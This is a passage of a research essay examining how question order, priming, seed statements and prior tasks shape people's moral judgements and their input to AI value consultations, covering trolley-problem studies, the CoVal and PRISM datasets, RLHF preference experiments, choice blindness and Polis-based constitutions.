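The evidence is less settled on whether order affects general principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that in the earlier study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they saw Switch first and 46% if they saw Push first. When the researchers also arranged the moral-luck cases to influence answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Philosophers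 seemed to be choosing a principle to fit judgements that order had already influenced.

The 2015 study did not reproduce this. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at rates of 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The cases they had seen did affect their answers about another principle, whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally. After Drop, 32% of philosophers said it was better, compared with 22% after Push. A consultation that moves from examples to principles could also affect people's answers through its choice of examples, whatever their order.

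### The veil of ignorance as a deliberate prior task

In all these experiments, participants had no reason to want order to affect their answers. Some researchers, however, set an earlier task in the hope that it will improve later answers. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. In an experiment, participants answer a question from behind this veil before they answer the one the researchers care about.

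*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some participants first said what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then faced an ordinary version of the same dilemma. When the dilemma was whether self-driving cars should sacrifice a passenger or a larger number of pedestrians, these participants were more willing than the others to support a policy of saving the larger number. The exercise also moved answers towards the greater good in the footbridge dilemma, a medical dilemma and a choice between charities with real money. The researchers tested simpler explanations, including anchoring on the first answer, and found that they did not account for the results.

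Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the idea to AI in five studies with 2,508 people. In one version, participants played a game of harvesting trees from fields of unequal quality, with help from an AI assistant. They chose whether the assistant would maximise the group's total harvest or give priority to the worst-off player. People who chose behind the veil, before knowing their own position, favoured helping the worst-off more often than people who already knew theirs, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. In a later round, everyone knew their position and some had a selfish reason to change their choice. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their original choice.

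That is the best evidence here of a lasting change, but the change lasted only from one round of an experiment to the next, which is far from showing a settled opinion. The veil also had different effects in the two projects. With lives at stake, it made people more likely to favour saving the greater number. In the harvest game, it made them more likely to favour the worst-off over the greatest total. These results are consistent, since someone who might be any of the people in the road has the best chance of surviving if the car spares the larger group, while someone who might draw the poor field has reason to protect whoever gets it. But they mean that a veil exercise is not a neutral way to remove bias from people's answers, because its effect depends on the choice organisers ask people to make.

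### Three ways to read a changed answer

Suppose a participant would approve of diverting the trolley (Switch) if asked about it first, but disapproves after considering Push. Approval may be the correct answer, and considering Push may have biased the participant against it. Or considering Push may have taught the participant something relevant to Switch. The participant may also have had no settled view to distort or improve, and formed one while answering.

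The Göttingen experiment cannot settle which answer to Switch is correct. The bias reading is appealing because hardly anyone would give "I heard the other story first" as a reason for a moral verdict. The baseline also seems to support it, since people who began with Switch answered much as people did who saw nothing else. But an answer is not more likely to be right just because it was given in isolation. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, the participants who saw Push first were the ones who judged Switch correctly.

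Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, whose criticism Schwitzgebel (2015) discusses, argue that order effects may reflect learning. They distinguish "updating effects", measured as participants work through the cases, from "genuine ordering effects", measured only after participants have seen every case. In most trolley experiments, participants rate each story before reading the next, so someone judging Switch second has considered one more case than someone judging it first. That person may have noticed that the man on the side track, like the man on the bridge, never agreed to die. People who start with Switch may notice this too when they reach Push, but by then they have already rated Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues deliberately prevented participants from going back to change a rating.

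Lombrozo's experiment is a better test because participants read both stories before rating either. They all had the same information, so new information cannot explain why the order of the stories shifted their ratings of Switch by 0.79 of a point.

Horne and Livengood also argue that order is sometimes evidence in itself. For example, an observer learns something different from a smile followed by a frown than from the same expressions in reverse. Schwitzgebel replies that two separate stories about trolleys have no such connection, and that philosophers who already know both have little to learn from a few minutes' reminder. He accepts their further point that perception is also subject to order effects and nobody stops trusting their eyesight for that reason. How much order effects matter depends on how large and how common they are.

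The 2015 study also tested whether people were responding to something relevant. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of 800 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, and 32% when they described how many would be saved. One defence of this difference is that people reasonably take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the same words should have the same effect whether they appear first or second. But when participants went on to a similar problem with the opposite wording, their answers shifted towards those the first wording had produced. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there may be some other rational explanation.

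The idea that people form preferences while answering owes much to the psychologist Paul Slovic. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) discusses experiments in which people choose between two bets and also put a price on each. Many choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. If people had a ranking stored in memory, both methods should have revealed it. Apparently choosing draws their attention to the odds, pricing draws it to the money, and they work out a preference based on what they are attending to.

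This account fits the asymmetry between the trolley cases. Many people seem to react firmly to pushing a man to his death and much more weakly to pulling a switch, so an earlier story could affect only the second reaction. The account fits less well with the results for philosophers, most of whom had met the cases before. The philosopher Regina Rini argued that experts should simply remember their answers. Peter Singer has written for decades about duties to the distant poor, and he would not need to work out his view again if a stranger asked about it. Rini thought that the order effects probably came from philosophers who had never formed an opinion on the trolley cases, or who knew that their reactions varied.

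Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem beforehand. Forty per cent of the philosophers said yes, and order affected them no less than the others. Rini replied that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable, so the question may not have identified the right people. The comparison also involved far fewer people than the main results, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives organisers little reason to think they can identify participants unaffected by order by asking people how sure they are.

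A preference that someone forms while answering can still be good or bad, even if they had no earlier opinion to compare it with. For example, a person with no opinion on medical chatbots may form one by thinking about patients who cannot see a doctor, or by repeating whatever rule the previous question brought to mind, and opinions formed in these two ways differ in quality.

### Do order effects make moral judgements unreliable?

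Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and other philosophers have argued that, because of such effects, nobody should rely on a moral intuition without independent support. Defenders of intuition answer that an effect undermines a given judgement only if it is likely to change it, and in most experiments the effect changes a minority of judgements.

In the 2015 study, the share of people who rated Push and Switch equally rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second. Order must therefore have changed the verdict of at least 21% of people. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out, but the data are also consistent with order affecting no one else. Group averages can't be used to identify the people who were affected, and the same limitation applies to a consultation.

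Schwitzgebel accepts that most people may be unaffected by this manipulation, but he doubts that this is much comfort. There are many other irrelevant influences, and someone who resists one may be swayed by another. Moral arguments also combine several judgements. If each of four judgements has an independent 80% chance of surviving a change of order, the chance that all four survive is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

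Both sides have a point, but they are mainly asking whether an individual is entitled to trust an intuition. A consultation combines many people's answers, so a minority can decide the result. If question order changes the answers of 20% of participants, all in the same direction, support for a principle can fall from 60% to 40%. The published result could therefore depend on question order even if the defenders are right that most moral judgements are robust.

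### Observations that would separate the readings

If people change their answer because they learned something from an earlier case, the change should still be there a week later, whereas a passing reaction to that case should fade. Horne and Livengood think a short experiment is unlikely to have a lasting effect on philosophers, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He worries that their judgements may differ from one occasion to the next. The philosopher Mike Otsuka has suggested that order might matter over a longer period, because philosophers' agreement about some trolley cases could reflect which cases they happened to meet first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors presented the cases and the conclusions they reached.

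If a changed answer lasted, that would be evidence against a passing bias, but it would not show that people had learned something, since answers changed only for consistency can also last. A follow-up some weeks later would need to repeat the question without the earlier item, and preferably without reminding people of their previous answers.

Researchers can also show participants both orders and ask which answer they stand by. If someone says "the footbridge made me see that the man on the track has no choice either", they are giving a reason for the change, which supports the learning reading. If they see no reason for the change and want to take it back, their response supports the bias reading. Someone who finds both answers equally acceptable may not have a settled preference. When a reader asked what would happen if philosophers knew about the order effect before reconsidering, Schwitzgebel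 replied that he did not know. Knowing about it might reduce the effect, or might increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent. The design would therefore need to vary which order people see first when they compare the two.

Finally, researchers can check whether the earlier item was relevant to the later question by replacing it with something equally unpleasant but unconnected, such as a description of a natural disaster. If people still rate Switch as less acceptable, they were not drawing a lesson about killing. In the example of an assistant that handles medical questions, an earlier item about how often such systems miss a serious illness is plainly relevant to whether the assistant should suggest a cause, but an item about a chatbot's rude jokes is not.

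Many earlier items are partly lessons and partly distractions. A story about one patient whom a chatbot harmed is relevant, but it may influence respondents more than a single case should, and people who disagree about medical chatbots will probably also disagree about whether it does. Organisers who classify earlier items as lessons or distractions are therefore taking a position on part of the question they meant to put to the public.

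## Studies in which people rate and rank AI responses

Some studies ask people which possible chatbot responses they prefer, instead of asking them to endorse principles. People who have never thought about whether an assistant should "assume an objective point of view" can still say which of two answers they would rather receive. But these studies usually ask each participant for dozens of judgements in a row, so order effects could easily arise.

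### OpenAI's study and the CoVal dataset

For its 2025 study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. In one, a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without breaking the law.

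Hitzig and colleagues built the CoVal dataset from a study in which participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choice. Participants then read six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the model should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

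General survey research suggests that each step could affect the next. Ranking leads people to compare responses, so one that leans slightly towards basic income looks more partisan beside a neutral response than beside an enthusiastic one. OpenAI deliberately generated responses that reflected different opinions, so participants probably saw sharper contrasts than a user who receives a single answer.

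Explaining the ranking may commit people to the reason they give. Suppose a participant ranks one response first and writes that it "gave a straight answer". She then rates a criterion saying that the model should take a clear, one-sided stance. She may rate it higher than she would have before the ranking, because a low rating would contradict what she has just written. The ranking also affects what she notices. If one of the four responses made claims without evidence, a criterion about citing studies may seem more important than if all four had cited them.

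The six pre-written criteria can influence one another and the criteria that participants write. Hitzig and colleagues caution that pre-written items help people with the task but may anchor their answers, keeping them close to what was supplied. Some participants may write variations on what they have just read, and others may leave out an idea that matters to them because the list already covers it. The added criteria therefore don't show what people would have thought of unprompted.

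Earlier prompts may also affect ratings. Someone who has just rated responses to the manager's question might give gender equality more weight when rating the next response, which in this study could have been about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal.

Any anchoring would mainly affect the criteria that carry the most weight in the score. To score a response on the full CoVal rubric, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. About 17 people reviewed each prompt, so a pre-written criterion that all of them rated gets a multiplier of 17^¼, or about 2, while a criterion that only its author rated gets a multiplier of 1. This is sensible, because one person's rating is a poor guide to what a crowd thinks, but it gives the organisers' criteria about twice the weight of those that participants wrote.

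Neither OpenAI nor Hitzig and colleagues mention randomizing the order of the prompts, responses or criteria, and neither estimates any order effect. Both describe ranking as the first step for everyone, so no group rated criteria first. Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on new responses, with returning and new participants. This measured how well the rubrics predict rankings, but it doesn't show whether ranking had influenced the rubrics. OpenAI has released the data, so other researchers could check whether earlier prompts affected later answers if the order of prompts varied at random and the files record it.

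A split-ballot version of the study would have had limited power to detect order effects for any single prompt. With 17 people per prompt, about eight would rank before rating the criteria and about eight would do the reverse. If ratings of a criterion had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference would be 5 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 2.5 points, so only a shift of about 5 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Combining hundreds of prompts would give a much more precise estimate of the average shift, but large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out and leave an average near zero.

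### Priorities first, ratings afterwards

In PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, people stated their general priorities before they saw any responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure and reanalyses the results.

Participants first answered questions about themselves and their experience with language models, and described in their own words what they wanted an AI to do. They then rated the importance of eight attributes of AI responses, such as being "factual and informative", from 0 to 100. After this survey, they held up to seven conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well the answer they had scored highest did on seven of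 the eight attributes, and then how much each attribute had mattered in their choice.

The survey listed the eight attributes in a random order for each person, so Chen and colleagues could measure order effects directly. They compared how important people rated an attribute when it came first with how important they rated it in each later position. The largest difference was 1.4 points out of 100, and the differences taken together were not statistically significant. The standard errors were about 0.65 points, so an average shift of more than 3 points is unlikely.

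This is good evidence that position in a short list of attributes hardly matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of the attribute that came just before. If people rated safety 5 points higher just after rating creativity, and 5 points lower just after rating factuality, the average for each position might not change. PRISM has enough data to test for this, since any given attribute came immediately after any other for about one in eight of the 1,500 respondents, but Chen and colleagues report only the test for position.

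The study mainly tested whether people give higher ratings to responses with the qualities they say they value. It analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants, and compared only responses to the same message from the same person. For each attribute, it tested whether people who gave the attribute a relatively high priority also gave it more weight in their ratings.

The link between participants' priorities and their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. When they used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a measure of factual content, the average link was 0.09 rating points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), so there may have been no link. When they used other participants' judgments of how well each model did on the attribute, the average link was 0.93 points (standard error 0.23). This second link disappeared when the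 researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so it does not simply reflect a general preference for better models.

For comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in response length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, though the survey had never asked about length. Adding people's stated priorities to a statistical model also did not detectably improve its predictions of which response they would prefer. Organisers who ask only about broad attributes may therefore miss much of what influences people's judgements.

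### Could the survey have created the link?

Everyone in PRISM stated their priorities before rating any responses. Without a comparison group that rated responses first, nobody can tell from these data how much of the link between priorities and ratings came from the order of the questions.

To create the link, the survey would have to affect each person most strongly on the attributes that they had rated as important. Reminding everyone to pay attention to factual accuracy would not be enough, because accuracy would then carry more weight for all participants, including those who had given it a low priority. An effect that differs between people in this way is plausible, because someone who has just given factual accuracy 95 out of 100 may look out for it in the responses, or may want their ratings to be consistent with what they said.

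The checks that Chen and colleagues made do not rule out priming. Participants never saw how others perceived the models, but people whose attention the survey had drawn to accuracy would probably notice it in the same models as everyone else. The test with mismatched attributes doesn't rule out priming either, because priming would also be specific to the attribute. The absence of a clear link with the text features is also inconclusive. Most of those features hardly corresponded to what people perceived, so the analysis could have missed an effect of priming as easily as a real preference.

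Checking whether the link weakens over successive conversations may not reveal the survey's influence, because the questions after each conversation mentioned the same attributes and could have kept them in participants' minds. A better design would randomly assign half the participants to state their priorities at the end. This would show how much the order matters, but it would not produce a neutral measure, because rating responses can also influence the priorities people state afterwards, much as trolley cases sometimes influenced the principles that philosophers endorsed.

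The questions after each conversation raise a similar problem. People who thought a response did well on an attribute tended to say that the attribute had mattered in their choice, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association with the matching text feature was only 0.01. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared wording, or reasons that people reconstructed after choosing, could explain some of the stronger association. Question order could also contribute, because someone who has just rated a response 90 for creativity may be reluctant to say that creativity mattered little in their choice.

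Participants whose written feedback in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ones. The most natural explanation is that they had always preferred short answers. But writing "this was too long" could also have made them more alert to length the next time, and PRISM did not vary whether people gave feedback.

### The order of items in labelling tasks

Researchers who study data labelling have more direct evidence because they have varied order deliberately. In the tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues, the labels for offensive language depended on which round came first. Layout may matter too. In a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, annotators who gave both labels on one screen called 41.3% of tweets hate speech and 40.0% offensive, while those who answered the two questions in sequence called 39.3% hate speech and 33.8% offensive.

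In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' judgements of tweets changed with the order in which they saw the tweets. The effect differed among the five versions of the labelling task they tested, so a correction worked out for one version may not suit another.

An annotator's comment in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests one way order can affect ratings. When the annotator was scoring texts for subjectivity, a run of very subjective texts seemed to make them notice objectivity more, so they scored the texts that followed lower than they otherwise might have. This looks like a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression, and the researchers did not test it.

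The Estonian researchers showed the texts to each annotator in a different random order, and they suggest that this may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. In a consultation, random order also makes people appear to disagree more than they would if they had all seen the same sequence. Its advantage is that order effects tend to cancel out in the average, whereas in a fixed order they push all the answers to an item in the same direction and make the average misleading. Organisers who use random order and want to report how divided the public is would need to separate disagreement about values from the effects of seeing items in different orders.

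All of this evidence concerns short texts with fixed labels. Ranking four long responses to a moral question takes more thought, and the effect of order could be larger or smaller.

### Training and reflection before the task

Developers usually train or instruct people before asking them for preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge without changing what they want. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's choices between alternatives. It works best when people choose the way the training method assumes.

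Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves across a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. In each comparison, participants said which of two short paths they preferred. They could judge a path by the points the vehicle had earned so far or by how close its moves were to the best possible ones. These standards can conflict, because a vehicle that collects a coin and heads the wrong way may have more points so far than one that heads straight for its destination.

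In the first experiment, 39 people saw the points for each path, 43 saw a measure of how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones, and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use these figures, but each group that saw one made choices that fitted it better than the control group's choices did.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to use one of the standards before they made any choices, and their choices again moved towards that standard. Each group had only ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. The statistical test compared individual choices, so it probably overstates how confident anyone should be that other people would respond the same way.

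A third experiment is closer to a consultation in which one task follows another. People learned a standard in one game and then made choices in another with different rules. Training on points earned carried over to the new game, but training on the quality of the moves did not. The researchers suspect that the move-quality standard was too tiring to learn and apply, and people trained on it reported more trouble staying focused. In further experiments, changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some standards in some settings.

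These experiments show that earlier training can change the standard people use, but not that it changes their values, because the researchers had told participants what counted as success. In a consultation on AI values, people disagree about what counts as success. If they choose differently after reading that they should look for "the most helpful response", organisers cannot tell whether the instruction clarified the task or suggested what should count as success.

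Telling people what their answers are for can also affect them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it better norms. Organisers can hardly hide the purpose of a public consultation, and perhaps they should not want to, because people's views on how an AI should behave towards everyone are arguably a better basis for rules than the answers they personally like.

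Another way to prepare people is to have them reflect on their own lives. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports a study of 104 people who labelled posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers made the posts ambiguous so that people with different backgrounds might read them differently. Before labelling, 60 participants read a short account of a public dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own experience. The software then turned the conversation into a first-person story, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

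On a five-point harm scale, the average rating was 3.12 with the reflection exercise and 2.78 without it. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings was 17.3% with the exercise and 9.5% without it. The groups had different mixes of topics, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because ratings were higher with the exercise for 25 of the 30 posts.

Munir and colleagues accept that participants might have guessed that the researchers wanted harsher ratings, but point out that people who did the exercise disagreed more with one another. However, disagreement would also increase if only some participants tried to please the researchers. The ratings of posts about gender are harder to explain in that way. Their average harm rating hardly changed, at 2.94 without the exercise and 2.88 with it, but the ratings varied much more. Apparently the exercise led some people to see more harm and others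 less.

Munir and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because people drew on relevant experience they would otherwise have ignored. Others could call it priming. Munir and colleagues themselves warn that anyone who can reliably shift judgements of harm could use the method to produce the labels they want.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

In a psychology experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

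Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better response in 20 pairs. For ten of the pairs, the next page showed one response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked it. In four of those ten, it was the response they had rejected. They could no longer see the two responses side by side.

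Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people detected none. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share that went undetected. That interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The explanations suggest that people were less easily fooled than the headline figure implies. Language models classified them, with manual checks:

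| What the explanation showed | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| The reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The reasons fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| The reasons were too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the swapped response. In more than a third, people seem to have remembered something about their real choice but did not object. Nine participants raised no objection during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or thought the swap wasn't worth complaining about.

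The experiment shows that an explanation someone writes after choosing can depend on what is on the screen at that moment. It does not show that people have no preferences between AI responses, since the pairs came from an existing dataset and participants had little reason to care about many of them. The finding matters for OpenAI's study because the team used an AI model to judge whether participants' explanations of their rankings supported changes to the Model Spec that researchers proposed. Nobody had swapped these participants' choices, so their explanations were presumably more reliable than those in Wu's experiment, but they may still have reflected whatever was easiest to say about the response in view.

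Wu did not test whether the swaps changed people's later choices, but experiments outside AI suggest that they can. In one that Wu cites, people's later choices between faces followed the swapped choice. In another, secretly reversing people's answers on political issues changed how they intended to vote. If an organiser shows participants an inaccurate summary of their views, they could therefore fail to correct it, and it could also influence their later answers.

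Wu also tested how wrong preferences in the training data affect a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score AI responses. Wu trained two reward models of different sizes on a large set of human choices, after swapping some of the choices at random. With 10% of the choices swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Swapping close calls did more damage than swapping clear cases. With 30% of the choices swapped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs when the swaps involved the closest calls, and 23% when they involved the clearest cases.

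Order effects may also occur mostly in close calls, since people with mixed views seem to be most susceptible. However, Wu's random swaps did not favour any particular kind of response, whereas an order effect could push many choices in the same direction, so the figures don't indicate how much damage a given order effect would do. A more direct test would be to train a separate reward model on the preferences gathered in each order, as Kern and colleagues did with labels for tweets.

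## Processes in which people read information and other people's views

Some organisers want participants to be influenced by what they read and hear. They ask people to vote on other participants' statements, or provide information and arrange a discussion before asking for opinions. If someone changes their mind because of a fact or argument they had not considered, the process has worked as intended. But participants are also exposed to unintended influences, such as which of several hundred statements they happened to see first. Comparing their opinions before and after does not show which kind of influence caused any change.

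### Voting on other people's statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project held a consultation on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Huang and colleagues, who ran it, recruited 1,002 American adults and began with 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on each statement they saw. Before they could write a statement, they had to vote on 30, or on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. According to the instructions, they could finish after 40 votes.

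Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, reworded some of the rest, and ended up with 275.

Polis varies which statements each person sees and in what order. The standard software picks each person's next statement at random from those they have not voted on, with higher odds for new statements with few votes, statements that attract agreement, and statements that help to distinguish groups of like-minded voters. Statements that many people have passed on come up less often. Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis and do not give its selection rule.

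Participants saw very different sets of statements. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which does not match their totals.) A typical participant judged only about one in seven of the 275 statements, and two people who each saw 38 at random would have had about five in common.

Many order effects should cancel out, as with random order in a labelling task. For example, one seed statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. General survey research suggests that people who have just agreed with one may be less willing to agree with the other. If half of the participants see each statement first, neither gains an advantage.

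The order in which Polis participants see statements also depends on when they arrive. The first participants can vote only on the seed statements and a few additions, while later ones can vote on hundreds. A statement added near the end gets votes only from late arrivals, who have read a different mix of statements from early voters.

### From votes to principles

Huang and colleagues used Polis's standard method to divide participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", or GAC:

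GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here P(agree | group A, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with statement s. With more than two groups, the formula multiplies the probabilities for all of them. A statement that one group unanimously rejects scores 0 however popular it is with everyone else, which helps protect minorities.

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. A statement scores 0.731 and qualifies if 86% of one group and 85% of the other agree with it. If agreement is two percentage points lower in each group, it scores 0.697 and does not qualify.

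Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. If the votes were divided equally among the statements, each statement got about 139, and a score near the cut-off would have a standard error of about 0.05. Unlike chance, an order effect could favour the same statements however many people took part.

### Did the seed statements matter?

Huang and colleagues accept that the choice of seed statements was subjective, but think it unlikely that this materially affected the result, because there were 275 statements in the end and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

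This argument is reasonable for voting, since once there were 275 statements, someone who voted on 38 of them at random would have seen about three seeds. But it overlooks the effect of seeds on what people write. Under the voting rule, at least the first ten participant statements came from people who had to vote on all 21 seeds before they could write anything. Later participants then read those statements, so the seeds could influence people who never saw them.

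Moderation could also have favoured the seeds. Moderators could remove a participant's statement as a duplicate if it made the same point as a seed, so everyone else would vote only on the organisers' wording of that point.

At least five of the 21 seeds became principles in the public's final constitution, on their own or merged with similar statements. For instance, the seed "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" became "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". Three of those five were among the seven seeds inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues estimate that the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlap by roughly half, and the seeds probably explain some of this overlap.

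These principles still needed broad support, and participants might well have proposed them anyway, since most people would think without prompting that a chatbot should be helpful and should not threaten anyone.

It is harder to tell whether the seeds shaped the participants' own ideas. Huang and colleagues report that one of the biggest differences between the constitutions was the public's emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. One seed was that the AI should balance both sides of controversial political issues, and a participant later wrote that it should provide "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". That participant may have been echoing the seed or expressing a common opinion. But the public's constitution also emphasised accessibility for people with disabilities more, which none of the seeds mentioned, so participants did more than rework what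 the organisers had given them.

There is a good case for using seed statements. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. The lack of seeds plausibly explains this, but Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to versions with and without them, so other differences between the pilots and the main study may have contributed.

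Leaving out the seed statements would not remove the influence of early statements, because the first few participants would then set the example for everyone else. Their statements might also be less varied than a list that organisers had tried to balance. Huang and colleagues sorted possible seeds by type, including statements that promoted good behaviour, ruled out bad behaviour or were likely to cause controversy, and aimed for a fairly even spread.

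The voting data are public, so other researchers could check whether early contributions resemble the seeds more closely than late ones do. Such a pattern would not prove that the seeds influenced people, since the most obvious ideas may occur to people first. Running the same consultation with several sets of seeds would be a much better test.

### Collective dialogues

Participants in the Anthropic consultation could not discuss the statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that future processes might let people deliberate and show them examples of how models behave. A collective dialogue is one way to do this with hundreds of people at once. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used the method to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

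Participants learn about the issue, then deliberate, and then give the views that the organisers will use. The dialogue takes place in writing on a platform called Remesh, where a moderator sends information, polls and open questions. After answering an open question, participants say whether they agree with some of the other answers and choose between pairs of them. There can be hundreds of answers, too many for each person to read, so software estimates how each person would have voted on the rest.

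In this process, participants write their own answer to a question before they read other people's, whereas in Polis they must vote on other statements before they can add one. Writing first prevents other people's answers from influencing a participant's answer to the same question. Those answers can still influence the participant's later answers, and the organisers do not want to prevent this, because they hope that participants will learn from one another.

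Some of the influence depends on how the organisers run the dialogue. In a live session, participants see how many others agreed with their answer and a selection of representative answers. The moderator can also change the planned questions in response to what people say, so participants in two live sessions on the same topic may answer in different contexts. People who take part at different times do not see these results, but they still judge earlier participants' answers. Any change the moderator makes partway through affects only later participants.

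Konya and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to help turn the points of agreement into a draft policy. They revised the draft after consulting experts and the public, then held a final dialogue to measure support. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the guidelines, depending on the topic.

Before that final vote, participants learned about the issue and how the policy was developed. Telling them this is fair, because how a policy was developed is a legitimate reason to trust it. But hearing that members of the public and experts helped write it could make people more willing to approve it. The result therefore measures support among people who know the policy's history, and support could be lower among people who see only the text.

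### What 96% support measures

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) reported even higher support in a study of how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. They asked the public to choose objectives, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions", and mental health experts to write rules that would achieve them. Their reasoning was that the public should decide what outcomes it wants and experts should judge how to bring them about.

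The study covered three kinds of question, from general information to emergencies. In the first dialogue, about 300 people learned about the kind of question under discussion, shared relevant experiences and considered trade-offs. They then proposed good and bad outcomes, as well as values the chatbot should respect. GPT-4 turned the most widely supported ideas into a list of objectives, which seven mental health experts revised.

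In the second dialogue, about 300 people voted on the revised list. The organisers explained how important the votes were, gave information about the subject, and then asked participants to:

1. vote on the list of objectives as a whole;
2. vote on each good outcome and rank them all;
3. do the same for the bad outcomes and then the values;
4. vote on the whole list again.

In the last vote, support ranged from 96% to 98% across the three kinds of question, with a margin of error of two points. Someone who had just approved nearly every item might find it hard to reject the list, and ranking the items could make them seem more acceptable by focusing attention on which was best. But people who have considered every item are better informed about what they are approving, which is why Konya and colleagues asked again at the end.

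Participants also voted on the whole list at the start, but Konya and colleagues do not report the result. If support was already 96%, the tasks in between did little to raise it. If it was much lower, answering the detailed questions made a difference, but it would still be unclear whether people had learned something or merely wanted to be consistent.

Konya and colleagues contrast these figures with the 76% support for an earlier mental health policy developed by a similar process. They suspect that objectives are easier to agree on than policies, because people can want the same outcome while disagreeing about how to achieve it. This is plausible, and the objectives were also hard to oppose, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to leave users with "harmful stereotypes or stigmas about mental health". However, the two studies differed in content and procedure, so the comparison cannot show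 how much of the increase in support came from asking about objectives.

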